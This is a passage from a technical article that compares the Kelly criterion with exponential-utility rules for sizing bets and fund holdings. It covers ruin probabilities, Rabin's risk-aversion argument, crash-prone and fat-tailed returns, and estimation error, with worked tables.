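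Whelan is right that the half-Kelly stake doesn't exactly match the best stake for γ = 2, and the match can be poor for a bettor with a large edge, but few bettors have one. The same paper cites reports that StarLizard, a betting firm run by one of the world's best-known professional gamblers, aims for average profits of 1% to 3% of the amount staked. With an edge of 2% at even money, the two stakes differ by less than 0.1%. At ten to one they differ by less than 0.5%. For a bettor with $100,000, the half-Kelly stake is then $100 and the best stake is $99.60.

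In Whelan's simulations, bettors with γ = 2 also risked about half as much as those with log utility. On events with five possible winners, bettors with moderate errors in their beliefs put an average of 7.11% of their wealth at risk if they had log utility and 3.67% if they had γ = 2. When the errors were larger, the figures were 14.66% and 7.98%. These are averages, and the ratio on individual bets can be further from a half. Still, dividing the Kelly fraction by γ is accurate enough for a share fund or a typical sports bet, and a bettor's uncertainty about p or γ will usually matter far more than the error this introduces.

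## An investor whose wealth doubles or halves: constant dollars against a constant fraction

An exponential investor with a = 0.00001 and a Kelly investor each have $100,000 and hold $80,000 of the fund. If their wealth changes, the exponential investor still wants to hold $80,000, while the Kelly investor wants to hold 80% of the new wealth.

| Wealth | Kelly investor holds | Exponential investor holds | Exponential holding as a share of wealth | Exponential investor's Kelly multiple | Exponential investor's growth above the safe rate |
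|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | 160% | 2 | 0% |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | 80% | 1 | 2.0% |
| $200,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 | 40% | 1/2 | 1.5% |

Dividing the exponential investor's fraction of wealth, m/(aWσ²), by the Kelly fraction gives a Kelly multiple of 1/(aW), which doubles whenever wealth halves. At $50,000 the multiple is 2, and the fund adds nothing to long-run growth. At lower levels of wealth, it reduces growth. With $25,000 left, an $80,000 holding is 320% of wealth. The expected gain is still $4,000 a year, or 16% of wealth, but volatility lowers the compound growth rate by 32 percentage points.

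The wealth effect is the change in an investor's risky holding when their wealth changes. Border (2018), in *Investment and Risk Aversion*, proves that an investor who holds a risky asset will hold more dollars of it after becoming slightly richer if absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, and fewer if it rises. The result doesn't require normal returns.

At the best holding, the value of an extra invested dollar's gains in good years offsets the value of its losses in bad years. Each extra dollar of wealth makes the gains and losses matter less, by a proportion equal to the investor's absolute risk aversion in those years. If absolute risk aversion is higher in bad years, when the investor is poorer, the losses lose importance faster than the gains, so the investor buys more. Under exponential utility, both lose importance at the same rate, so the investor keeps the same dollar amount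 invested.

### Who buys and who sells after a loss

How each investor trades after a loss depends on where the loss comes from. Suppose the fund falls by 10%, so that each investor has $72,000 in the fund and $92,000 in total. The exponential investor buys $8,000 of the fund to get back to $80,000. The Kelly investor wants 80% of $92,000, or $73,600, and buys $1,600, a fifth as much. After a 10% rise, the exponential investor sells $8,000 and the Kelly investor sells $1,600.

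Now suppose the fund's price hasn't changed and each investor pays a $10,000 medical bill out of the safe asset. The Kelly investor, with $90,000 left, sells $8,000 of the fund, while the exponential investor doesn't trade.

A Kelly investor who borrows to invest sells after a fall. If the Kelly fraction were 160%, an investor with $100,000 would borrow $60,000 and hold $160,000 in the fund. A 10% fall would leave $144,000 in the fund and $84,000 of wealth. The Kelly holding would then be 160% of $84,000, or $134,400, so the investor would have to sell $9,600. The exponential investor always buys after a fall, even with borrowed money, though the lender may well refuse to finance the purchase.

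### Median wealth over many years

Suppose the safe rate is zero, and lenders let the exponential investor keep investing when in debt. The exponential investor's gains and losses then add up, so after t years this investor's wealth is normally distributed with a mean and median of $100,000 + $4,000t and a standard deviation of $20,000 × √t. The Kelly investor's gains and losses compound, so median wealth is $100,000 × exp(0.02t). The last two columns of the table show 10th-percentile outcomes.

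| Years | Exponential: median | Kelly: median | Exponential: worst tenth | Kelly: worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $140,000 | $122,000 | $59,000 | $54,000 |
| 20 | $180,000 | $149,000 | $65,000 | $47,000 |
| 40 | $260,000 | $223,000 | $98,000 | $44,000 |
| 63 | $352,000 | $353,000 | $149,000 | $46,000 |
| 100 | $500,000 | $739,000 | $244,000 | $57,000 |

At a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, the Kelly investor's median wealth stays below the constant-dollar investor's for about 63 years, longer than most people invest. When the two investors start with the same holding, this period is about 2.5/S² years, where S is the fund's Sharpe ratio. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, it would be about 16 years.

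This is consistent with the earlier finding that the Kelly fraction gives the fastest growth, because that finding compared only fixed fractions. Among those, the Kelly fraction gives the highest median on every date. A constant $80,000 isn't a fixed fraction, since its share of wealth rises after losses and falls after gains.

Two moves of the fund show what this does. Suppose the fund rises or falls by 10%, twice, with equal odds each time.

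| Path of the fund | Exponential investor ends with | Kelly investor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up | $116,000 | $116,640 |
| Up, down | $100,000 | $99,360 |
| Down, up | $100,000 | $99,360 |
| Down, down | $84,000 | $84,640 |

The two investors' averages are equal. The Kelly investor does better when the fund keeps moving in one direction, because they have more at risk during a run of gains and less during a run of losses. The exponential investor does better when gains and losses alternate. Over many years, most paths mix runs and alternations, and the median outcome comes from one of these mixed paths.

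Exponential investors do worse at both extremes. After 20 years, the luckiest tenth of Kelly investors have at least $469,000, compared with $295,000 for the luckiest tenth of exponential investors. In the worst 1% of cases, a Kelly investor has at most $18,600, while an exponential investor owes at least $28,000.

Over a long enough period, the Kelly investor is still almost certain to end up richer. An exponential investor who reaches $500,000 has only 16% of it in the fund, so their wealth grows at about 0.7% a year, while the Kelly investor's keeps growing at 2%. If both face the same returns, the exponential investor has about a 61% chance of being ahead after 20 years, 40% after 100 years and 23% after 200 years. That chance keeps falling towards zero, but few investors should care what happens after 200 years.

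### The chance of reaching zero

To find the chance that the exponential investor ever runs out of money, look for a function of wealth that stays the same on average from one moment to the next. Over a short time h, the investor's gain is normal with mean xmh and variance x²σ²h. By the formula from the one-year problem, the average of exp(−θ × gain) for a positive number θ is

exp(−θxmh + θ²x²σ²h/2).

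This equals 1 when θ = 2m/(xσ²). With that θ, exp(−θ × wealth) is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value.

It starts at exp(−θW). If the investor is eventually ruined, it equals 1 at that moment, because wealth is then zero. If not, wealth grows without limit and the quantity shrinks to zero. Its long-run average is therefore just the probability of ruin, and since the average never changes, that probability must be exp(−θW). With the exponential holding x = m/(aσ²), θ is 2a, so the chance of ever reaching zero is

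exp(−2aW).

In the running example, aW is 1, so the chance of ever being ruined is exp(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance of ruin within the first 20 years is 7.8%. The chance of ever being ruined does not depend on the fund's mean or variance, because an investor offered a better fund holds more of it. It does depend heavily on starting wealth. Among investors who hold the same $80,000 in the fund, it is 37% for one who starts with $50,000 and 1.8% for one who starts with $200,000.

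The Kelly investor's wealth never reaches zero in continuous time, since each loss takes only a share of what is left. But the same argument, applied to the logarithm of wealth, shows that it falls at some point to a fraction d of its starting value with probability d. For example, it has an even chance of falling to half its starting value at some point. For an investor who holds a multiple k of the Kelly fraction, the probability is d^(2/k − 1), so half Kelly gives d³.

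| Wealth ever falls to | Kelly, $80,000 at first | Exponential, always $80,000 | Half Kelly, $40,000 at first | Exponential, always $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half its start | 50% | 37% | 12.5% | 13.5% |
| A quarter | 25% | 22% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| A tenth | 10% | 17% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Zero | 0% | 13.5% | 0% | 1.8% |

Starting with $80,000, the Kelly investor is more likely than the exponential investor to lose half or three quarters of their money, but less likely to lose nearly all of it. The two are equally likely to fall to about 20% of their starting wealth.

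All of this assumes that the exponential investor can borrow. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *A General Investment Model*, make the same assumption and call it unrealistic, though "of minor importance to a sufficiently wealthy investor". This holds for an investor with $1 million and a = 0.00001, who has about one chance in 100 million of ever falling to $80,000, the level at which borrowing would begin. With $100,000, the same investor could fall that far in one bad year. If this person can't borrow and puts everything into the fund whenever wealth is below $80,000, the Kelly multiple stops rising at 1.25, and in the continuous model ruin becomes impossible.

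### Avoiding ruin when income is uncertain

The best theoretical case for constant dollars comes from the study of ruin. This is surprising, because an investor who only wants to avoid ruin, and whose wealth is otherwise safe, should hold nothing in the fund. Cutting the constant holding from $80,000 to $40,000 lowers the chance of ruin from 13.5% to 1.8%, and further cuts bring it as close to zero as the investor likes.

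The link between exponential utility and avoiding ruin began with an article on betting systems that Thomas Ferguson published in 1965. Ferguson and Gilstein later wrote that the article showed exponential utility arising naturally, as the limiting case of a very rich man who wants only to avoid going broke. Ferguson studied a gambler who bets in separate rounds, and conjectured a general link between minimising the probability of ruin and maximising exponential utility. Such a link follows if the chance of eventual ruin falls exponentially with wealth, as exp(−θW). Minimising tomorrow's average chance of ruin is then the same as maximising the average of −exp(−θW), which is exponential utility with a = θ.

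Browne (1995), in *Optimal Investment Policies for a Firm With a Random Risk Process*, confirmed the conjecture for a firm that has a random cash flow it can't control and can invest in one risky stock. Because of the cash flow, the firm can go bankrupt under any investment strategy, even if it holds no stock.

A hypothetical family business has $100,000 in reserve. Its profits average $3,000 a year with a standard deviation of $20,000 and are unrelated to the fund's returns. The safe rate is zero. If the business also holds x dollars of the fund, its wealth grows by an average of 3,000 + 0.05x dollars a year, with a variance of 400 million + 0.0625x². The chance of ruin is again exp(−θW), where θ is now twice this mean divided by this variance.

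| Dollars in the fund | θ | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.000015 | 22.3% |
| $40,000 | 0.00002 | 13.5% |
| $80,000 | 0.0000175 | 17.4% |
| $160,000 | 0.000011 | 33.3% |

The first $40,000 makes the business safer, because it adds more to average income, relative to its size, than it adds to risk. Setting the slope of θ to zero shows that the best holding satisfies

x = m/(θσ²),

which is the exponential rule with θ in place of a. The holding doesn't depend on the size of the reserve, so the business should keep $40,000 in the fund whether it has $50,000 or $1 million. Browne proved that varying the holding with wealth can't improve on this, and that the same policy gives the best chance of reaching any chosen higher level of wealth before a lower one.

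An investor normally has to choose a based on their own feelings about risk, but here the mean and variance of the cash flow and the fund determine it. If the same business lost $3,000 a year on average, ruin would be certain without the fund. The best holding would rise to $160,000, which would reduce the chance of ruin to 61%.

The match no longer holds if the safe asset pays interest, as Browne also proved. A business with a larger reserve then earns more safe income and needs the fund less. At a safe rate of 3%, with the same excess mean, repeating the calculation instant by instant gives a ruin-minimising holding of $40,000 when the reserve is nearly gone, $24,000 at $100,000 and $17,000 at $200,000. If the business instead maximises exponential utility on a fixed future date, its holding depends on the time left and not on wealth. *An optimal investment strategy with maximal risk aversion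 and its ruin probability* (Fernández, Hernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2008) extends this result to an insurance company facing random claims.

Browne assumed a cash flow that moves smoothly, but an insurer's claims arrive in lumps. In their 2002 preprint *Asymptotic Ruin Probabilities and Optimal Investment*, Gaier, Grandits and Schachermayer found that a constant dollar holding is still best for an insurer with a large reserve, as long as very large claims are rare enough. In one of their examples, the insurer collects 15 units a year in premiums and faces an average of one claim a year, with a mean size of 10 units. It can invest in shares with a mean return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, while bonds pay nothing. With a reserve of 100 units and no investment, the classical upper bound on the chance of ruin is 3.6%. A constant holding of about 65 units in shares lowers the bound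 to 1.7%.

An insurer that keeps a constant fraction of its reserve in shares does much worse by this standard, because its chance of ruin falls only as a power of the reserve. If an insurer with a 1% chance of ruin doubles its reserve, the chance drops to 0.01% under an exponential law but only to 0.25% under an inverse-square law. The constant-fraction insurer bets more as it grows, so it can lose much of its accumulated reserve in a bad run in the market and be left exposed to a big claim.

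Gaier and colleagues don't offer this as advice for rich companies. They call minimising ruin an extremely conservative aim and suggest capping the probability of ruin, then maximising something else, such as dividends, which seems right. With $1 million in reserve and a zero safe rate, the family business would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of ruin. Keeping 96% of the reserve out of the fund to hold the risk that low would give up a lot of income for very little safety.

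### Becoming rich with a fixed a

A private investor with a fixed a has the same problem. With $10 million and a = 0.00001, the fund makes up 0.8% of the portfolio. Merton showed in 1969 that the share at risk falls towards zero as wealth grows, so the investor ends up with practically everything in the safe asset, living on the interest. He personally found constant relative risk aversion more plausible, but offered no data to support this.

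A more damaging objection starts from small bets. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Many people would, and the usual explanation is that they are risk-averse. With exponential utility, the refusal means that

½exp(100a) + ½exp(−110a) ≥ 1,

which requires a to be at least about 0.0009. That is 90 times the value in the running example, and it has consequences for larger sums. Exponential utility never rises above zero, so even an unlimited gain is worth only so much. An investor facing an even chance of losing L dollars will refuse whatever the possible gain is, if ½exp(aL) is at least 1, or L is at least 0.693/a. With a = 0.0009, that happens at a loss of about $760. The person who declined to risk $100 must also decline to risk $760 on a coin toss for a billion dollars. They can put at most about $880 into the fund, whether they own $10,000 or $10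 million.

Matthew Rabin's *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000) extends this kind of argument to any concave utility curve. Someone who turns down the even bet of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth will also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Refusing the small bet means the value of an extra dollar must fall quickly as wealth rises, and if the refusals continue at higher levels of wealth, the declines compound. With exponential utility and a of about 0.0009, an extra dollar is worth only 40% as much to a person who has gained $1,000, and about one nine-thousandth as much after a gain of $10,000.

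The table applies the calculation to other refusals, each with an even chance of losing $100.

| Gain refused | Lowest a | Loss that no gain can offset | Most in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $101 | 0.0001 | $7,000 | $8,080 |
| $105 | 0.0005 | $1,460 | $1,680 |
| $110 | 0.0009 | $760 | $880 |
| $125 | 0.0020 | $350 | $400 |
| $200 | 0.0048 | $144 | $166 |

The last row is a bet that Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. The colleague refused a single bet but was willing to take a hundred. Samuelson replied that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse the bet at every relevant level of wealth must also refuse the hundred. Rabin thinks this gets the lesson backwards, because the hundred bets have an expected profit of $5,000 and one chance in 2,300 of losing any money. He writes that "a good lawyer could have you declared legally insane"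 for refusing them. For expected utility to explain refusing the single bet, the colleague would have to value a dollar 800 billion billion times as highly when $10,000 poorer. Exponential utility with a = 0.0048 gives that ratio.

Rabin's general result requires a person to refuse the bet over a wide range of wealth. With exponential utility, a single refusal is enough, because constant absolute risk aversion means the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Rabin credits Bengt Hansson with an early example, from 1988, in which a person with exponential utility is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21 or nothing. That person would prefer the $7 to any lottery with less than about a 38% chance of winning, however large the prize. They would hold less than $12 in the fund.

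The Kelly rule avoids these absurd implications, but it can't explain the refusal either. A person with log utility turns down the bet to win $110 or lose $100 only if they own less than $1,100. A person with power utility and $100,000 would need a γ of about 91 to refuse it, and Merton's rule would then put the same $880 into the fund. Rich people refuse such bets too. The article *Anomalies in expected utility theory* describes an experiment, published in 2006 by Barberis and colleagues, that offered an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500 to clients of a bank's private wealth division, whose median wealth was above $10 million. 71% of them turned it down. Under exponential utility, none of those who refused should have more than about $4,400 in the fund.

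Rabin's explanation is that people judge each gamble separately, by its gains and losses, and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. He accepts that the curvature of utility over wealth probably explains much of people's caution about large risks. On that view, an investor shouldn't use small bets to work out a or γ. This answers the objection that a = 0.00001 is 90 times too low, but that value still implies odd choices at high wealth. An investor with that a refuses any bet with an even chance of losing $69,300, however much they could win, which is sensible for someone with $100,000 but very strange for someone with $10 million.

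### Resetting a as wealth changes

A defender of the exponential rule can reply that investors are free to change a as their wealth changes. An investor with $100,000 who uses a = 0.00001 can switch to 0.000005 if their wealth doubles, or to 0.00002 if it halves. The holding then becomes $160,000 or $40,000, and the loss that no gain can offset stays at 69% of wealth rather than at $69,300.

An investor who continuously resets a to 1/W makes the same trades as the Kelly investor. So does one who applies exponential utility to the portfolio's return with a coefficient of 1. The exponential formula is still a convenient way to calculate this year's holding, but it no longer describes what the investor wants over several years.

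Resetting the coefficient also makes the investor's plans inconsistent. Suppose that at $100,000 they use a = 0.00001 to plan for wealth in ten years, at a safe rate of zero. They plan to hold $80,000 in the fund throughout, even if wealth reaches $200,000. But if they reset the coefficient at that point, they will hold $160,000. Judged by the original coefficient, that is twice the best amount and makes the fund worth nothing to them. If wealth instead falls to $50,000, the reset halves the holding, and by the original coefficient they lose a quarter of the fund's benefit. Someone who expects to keep resetting should plan with a utility curve whose absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises, such as the logarithm.

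With the reset, most of the results that make exponential utility attractive no longer hold. Browne's theorem requires the same dollar holding at every level of wealth, so the family business no longer minimises its chance of ruin if it doubles its stake whenever its reserve doubles. In models of market prices, total demand for a share now changes when money moves between investors with different risk aversion. If $10,000 passes from an investor with γ = 2 to one with γ = 1, demand for the fund rises by $4,000, so an economist explaining the price has to track how much wealth each investor has.

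## A fund that can crash: both rules when returns are not normal

So far the Kelly rule has applied to bets that can't lose more than the stake and to prices that never jump. A fund with normal returns, held for a year without trading, fits neither description.

### Why normal returns break the Kelly rule

Suppose the safe rate is zero and the Kelly investor puts $80,000 of their $100,000 into the fund and leaves it there for a year. They lose everything if the fund falls by 125%, which is 5.2 standard deviations below its mean. If returns are normal, the chance of a fall at least that large is about one in ten million. Any larger fall would make the investor's wealth negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm, so their expected log wealth is undefined.

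If bankruptcy counts as minus infinity, expected log wealth is minus infinity for every holding except zero. Cutting the holding to 10% of wealth lowers the chance of ruin to about one in 10³⁵³, but any chance above zero has the same effect. Taken literally, the Kelly fraction for a fund with normal returns is therefore 0%, not 80%. Exponential utility avoids this problem because it is finite at every level of wealth, and under normal returns the probability of large losses shrinks faster than the penalty for them grows.

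One of three ways around the problem is continuous trading, as in Merton's model, where each small fall takes only a share of the remaining wealth. *Kelly Criterion* derives m/σ² as the limit of a series of small bets, but still has to assume that the random part of each bet is bounded, so that no single bet can wipe out the bettor.

Another way is to replace the logarithm with a quadratic, fz − f²z²/2, where z is the fund's return. This gives Whelan's approximation, m/(σ² + m²), and a fraction of 76.9%. The quadratic only hides the problem, because at a holding of 80% it treats the loss of everything as a loss of 78%. Laureti, Medo and Zhang (2007), in *Analysis of Kelly-optimal portfolios*, checked this approximation against exact numerical answers. The error was at most 3% when log returns had a variance of 0.01, but around 50% when the variance was 0.25.

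The remaining way is to use a distribution with bounded losses. Lognormal returns, which Merton's model produces over any finite period, can't be worse than −100%. No exact formula for the Kelly fraction is known in this case, but Laureti and colleagues derive a good approximation:

f = 1/2 + (mean log return)/(variance of log return).

In the running example, the mean log return is 5% minus half the variance, or 1.875%, so the fraction is 0.5 + 0.01875/0.0625 = 0.8, or 80%. Their next correction lowers it only to 79.7%, so the continuous-time fraction is again a good guide for someone who rarely trades.

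If returns are lognormal, the Kelly fraction must lie between 0 and 1 for anyone who can't trade within the period, because a large enough fall could leave a borrower in debt and a large enough rise could do the same to a short seller. If the fund's excess mean were 10%, the continuous-time Kelly fraction would be 160%, but an investor who could trade only once a day would have to stop at 100%. The fall that would bankrupt them at 160% is about 62 daily standard deviations, so this remote risk is a poor reason to avoid borrowing, and the risk of a real crash is a better one.

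The limit also affects how a Kelly investor spreads money across assets. Suppose two uncorrelated funds have excess means of 12% and 5% and standard deviations of 25% and 20%. In continuous time, the Kelly investor puts 192% of wealth into the first and 125% into the second. Under the approximation of Laureti and colleagues, an investor who can't borrow puts everything into the first fund, although the second is well worth holding on its own. They call this condensation.

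### A fund that loses 92% in a crash

A different fund gains 8% in 97 years out of 100, on average, and loses 92% in the other three. The safe rate is again zero. The mean return is 0.97 × 8% − 0.03 × 92% = 5%, the same as before. The variance is 0.0291, so the standard deviation is 17% and the Sharpe ratio is 0.29. By that ratio, this fund looks better than the original one.

One more dollar in the fund gains 8 cents with probability 0.97 and loses 92 cents with probability 0.03. On average, the gains add 7.76 cents and the losses subtract 2.76 cents. The investor should therefore keep buying until an extra dollar after a crash is worth 7.76/2.76 = 2.81 times as much to them as an extra dollar after a good year. This condition gives all three holdings.

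For the Kelly investor, a dollar is worth 1/W, so the ratio is wealth after a good year divided by wealth after a crash:

(1 + 0.08f)/(1 − 0.92f) = 2.81, which gives f = 0.68.

For the exponential investor, the ratio is exp(a × the difference in wealth). The two returns are 100 percentage points apart, so the difference in wealth is fW. With aW = 1,

exp(f) = 2.81, which gives f = 1.03.

An investor who maximises the mean minus half the variance acts as if the value of a dollar rose in a straight line as wealth fell below its average:

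(1 + 0.97f)/(1 − 0.03f) = 2.81, which gives f = 1.72.

This is the same as 0.05/0.0291, the mean over the variance.

| Rule | Fraction of wealth | Amount in the fund | Wealth after a good year | Wealth after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over variance | 1.72 | $171,800 | $113,700 | −$58,100 |
| Exponential, aW = 1 | 1.03 | $103,400 | $108,300 | $4,900 |
| Kelly | 0.68 | $67,900 | $105,400 | $37,500 |

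The order reflects how fast each investor's need for money grows during a large loss. Under log utility, that need grows without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a 62.5% loss brings the ratio to 2.81. Reaching the same ratio takes a 95% loss under exponential utility and a 158% loss on the straight line.

Dividing the mean by the variance gives too large a holding, as it did for the coin, because the formula assumes normal returns. If returns were normal with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 17%, a fall of 92% or more would happen in about one year in 150 million, but in this fund it happens in one year in 33. An investor with exponential utility who relied on the formula would expect a benefit worth $4,300 a year and get one worth $890. The correct holding gives a benefit worth $2,980 a year.

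The exponential investor's holding is also too large for anyone who wants growth. If someone kept 103% of their wealth in the fund, their wealth would shrink by about 1.3% a year in the long run. At the Kelly fraction, it would grow by 2.2% a year.

*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) works through a similar gamble, which gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05. Mean over variance gives a fraction of 1.65, the quadratic approximation gives 1.43, and the true Kelly fraction is 0.67. A bettor who can't borrow might cap either approximation at 100%. Their wealth would then shrink by 1.7% per bet, which is worse than not betting, while at the true Kelly fraction it would grow by 4%.

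Hsieh and Barmish also show that the quadratic approximation can lower the stake when the bet improves. Suppose a bet wins with probability 80% and otherwise loses the whole stake. If the profit from a win rises from 81 cents to $2 per dollar staked, the approximation cuts the stake from 62% of wealth to 41%, while the true Kelly stake rises from 55% to 70%.

They go too far in claiming that any rational gambler should stake at least as much when the prize grows. With aW = 1, an exponential bettor stakes 69% of wealth when the prize is $2 and only 55% when it is $4, and both stakes are correct for that bettor. Exponential utility levels off, so a smaller stake on the better bet is enough to gain most of the available utility. The test is still fair for an approximation to log utility, because the true Kelly stake on such a bet always rises with the prize.

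### Continuous trading with jumps

Continuous trading makes the Kelly rule usable with normal returns, but it doesn't protect an investor from a crash, because the price falls before anyone can sell. *Kelly Criterion* extends the growth formula to prices that jump. The extended formula has the usual terms for the mean and the variance, plus the expected change in log wealth from the jumps.

Suppose the crashing fund rises smoothly by 7.76% a year and loses 92% in sudden crashes that arrive at an average rate of three per century. At a safe rate of zero, the growth rate is

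g(f) = 0.0776f + 0.03 × ln(1 − 0.92f),

which is highest at f = 0.70. This is barely more than the 0.68 for someone who trades once a year. The same calculation for the exponential investor gives 1.12, while the continuous-time ratio of mean to variance is 1.97. The formula m/σ² therefore needs a price without jumps as well as frequent trading.

A 92% crash is reasonable for a risky loan or a single troubled company, but extreme for a broad fund of shares. Suppose instead that the fund in the running example keeps its everyday standard deviation of 25% and its excess mean of 5%, but also halves in price once every 50 years on average. With continuous trading, the Kelly fraction is 71%, the exponential investor with aW = 1 holds 73%, and mean over variance gives 74%. The choice of formula hardly matters for a fund like this. Including the crash matters more, because leaving it out would raise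 the answer to 80%.

### Where exponential utility fails

Expected exponential utility is finite when returns are normal, but not when the probability of large losses falls too slowly. The penalty for a loss of L dollars grows like exp(aL). If the probability of losing more than L falls more slowly than exp(-aL), the average penalty is infinite, so expected utility is minus infinity.

The Student's t distribution, a common model of share returns, is an example. Its curve resembles the bell curve near the middle, but far from the centre its height falls only as a power of the distance. With four degrees of freedom, a typical choice for fat tails, an outcome twice as far out is about one thirty-second as likely. But doubling the loss squares the penalty factor exp(aL). For large enough losses, the penalty therefore grows faster than the likelihood falls, however small a is.

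Rásonyi and Sayit (2025), in *Exponential utility maximization in small/large financial markets*, prove that an investor facing symmetric returns of this kind should put everything into the safe asset. This holds whatever the fund's mean, so the investor would not put even one dollar into a t-distributed fund with an excess mean of 50%. Markov writes that the Student's t case, which arises when the variance is unknown, "can only be studied numerically", but any finite numerical answer would depend on where the program cut off the tail.

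For someone who owns shares, the infinite penalty comes from losses that can't happen. If the distribution stops at −100%, the investor can lose no more than the amount invested, and expected utility is finite for every holding, including one bought with borrowed money. The best holding then depends on how likely large losses within that limit are.

A short seller has no such protection, because the price can rise without limit. If returns are lognormal, the average of exp(a × loss) is infinite for any short position. With an excess mean of −5%, the exponential investor would sell $80,000 of the running fund short under the normal-returns formula. With lognormal returns and no trading during the year, the best position is zero. But the exponential investor can still borrow to buy more, unlike the Kelly investor.

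Fat tails on the side of gains cause neither investor any trouble. *Kelly Criterion* gives the example of a bet whose return is the square of a Cauchy variable, which has such fat tails that it has no mean, minus one. The bet can't lose more than the stake, and its average return is infinite, so mean over variance is meaningless. The Kelly fraction is still exactly 50%, and in the long run wealth doubles with each bet. An exponential investor with aW = 1 stakes only about 19%, because very large winnings add almost nothing to their utility. In the crash example, by contrast, the exponential investor took more risk than the Kelly investor.

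Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan (2025), in *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection*, prove that investors with exponential, log or power utility always have a best portfolio in a one-period market, provided nobody can make a sure profit for nothing. For exponential utility, their test divides the utility lost from a large loss by the utility gained from an equal gain. This ratio is exp(ay) for an amount y. With a = 0.00001, it is 2.7 for $100,000 and 148 for $500,000. Because the ratio keeps growing with the amount, the investor will always stop adding to a position that can lose money at some point.

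An investor who cares only about expected wealth fails the test, because the ratio stays at 1. If a bond might default but pays more than the safe asset on average, this investor wants to borrow without limit to buy it. A cap on Value at Risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small chosen probability, may not stop them. If default is less likely than that probability, Value at Risk doesn't include the loss it would cause.

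The theorem guarantees that a best portfolio exists, but it may be the safe asset alone, as with Student's t returns.

### Exact formulas beyond the bell curve

Between the normal distribution and tails that are too heavy, there are fat-tailed distributions for which the exponential investor's holding still has an exact formula. Many of them are normal mean-variance mixtures. In such a model, chance first decides how turbulent the year will be, and then draws the return from a bell curve whose mean and variance depend on the turbulence. For one fund, the excess return is

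z = μ + βV + s√V × N,

where V is the turbulence, which is never negative, and N is a standard normal variable independent of it. A fund that is sometimes calm and sometimes turbulent has fatter tails than a normal one. If β is negative, turbulent years also have lower average returns, which stretches the distribution towards losses.

Once V is known, the return is normal, so the one-year derivation applies. Averaging the result over V gives an expected utility proportional to

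−exp(−axμ) × E[exp(−(axβ − a²x²s²/2)V)].

The average on the right is the Laplace transform of V, which has a known formula for many distributions. Rásonyi and Sayit show that the best holding is

x = (β + qμ)/(as²),

where q is a number that depends on the distribution of returns. If V is always 1, returns are normal, q is 1 and the formula reduces to m/(aσ²).

With several funds, β and μ become lists and a covariance matrix replaces s², but there is still only one q to find, and it doesn't depend on a or on wealth. All exponential investors who agree about the distribution therefore hold the same mix of risky assets, as they did with normal returns, and a only sets the total amount.

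If V has a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance ν, the result is the variance-gamma model, and q has an explicit formula. Writing A for β²/s² and C for μ²/s²,

q = [√(1 + Cν(2 + Aν)) − 1]/(Cν).

Rásonyi and Sayit's printed formula has a sign error. For the running fund with β = 0 and ν = 1, it gives a holding of $4.1 million. The corrected formula gives $78,460, slightly below the $80,000 for normal returns.

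The case ν = 1 is the asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose curve has a sharp peak and falls exponentially on each side. Markov and Markov derived allocation rules for it in 2023, after finding that it fitted the daily, weekly and monthly returns of 38 share indexes from 2002 to 2022 reasonably well. The table compares the symmetric version with the normal distribution for an investor with a = 0.00001, using a standard deviation of 25% throughout.

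| Excess mean | Holding, normal returns | Holding, Laplace returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $80,000 | $78,460 |
| 10% | $160,000 | $148,900 |
| 25% | $400,000 | $292,800 |
| 100% | $1,600,000 | $474,500 |

The holding rises in proportion to the excess mean when returns are normal, but levels off below √2/(aσ), or about $566,000, when they follow a Laplace distribution. At that size, the penalty for larger losses grows as fast as their probability falls, and expected utility becomes minus infinity. The limit matters mainly to traders who believe the excess mean is very large. For the fund in the running example, fat tails reduce the holding by only 2%, although the fund is about 100 times as likely to lose more than its whole price in a year with Laplace returns as with normal ones.

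Markov and Markov overstate the effect of skewness when they report that even a slight skew towards losses changes the holding by an amount comparable to the usual mean-and-variance term. Their μ is the location of the distribution's peak, which lies above the mean when returns are skewed towards losses. For daily returns on the S&P 500, the fitted peak is at 0.10% and the implied mean is about 0.07%. To a first approximation, their skewness term just corrects for this difference, and the rule is again the mean divided by the variance.

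Skewness has a smaller effect if the mean and standard deviation stay the same. If the example fund had the skew that Markov and Markov found in monthly S&P 500 returns, the exponential investor would hold about $74,900 instead of $78,460. Together, fat tails and skewness reduce the holding calculated for normal returns by about 6%.

Markov extends the formula to several assets. In the symmetric case, fat tails reduce every holding by the same proportion. An exponential investor with a = 0.00001 who can buy both the running fund and the foreign fund from the earlier example would hold about $52,000 and $65,000, instead of $53,333 and $66,667. Many portfolio managers rescale their holdings so that the fractions add up to 100%. Markov objects that this discards the information about tail risk, because in this case tail risk affects only the total.

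The Kelly rule can't use any of these distributions over a finite period, because all of them allow losses of more than 100%. With bounded losses, the investor usually has to find the Kelly fraction numerically. Standard software can do this because, as Hsieh and Barmish point out, expected log growth is a concave function of the holdings, so any local maximum is also the global maximum.

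## An investor who must estimate the mean and variance

So far both investors have known that the fund's excess mean is 5% and its standard deviation 25%. A real investor has only a record of past returns. Suppose the record covers 25 years, and returns in different years are independent, with the same mean and variance throughout. The natural estimate of m is the average of the 25 excess returns. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

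τ = σ/√25 = 5%,

which is as large as the mean itself. In about one history out of six, the average comes out below zero, and in another one out of six it comes out above 10%. To bring the standard error down to 1%, the investor would need 625 years of data.

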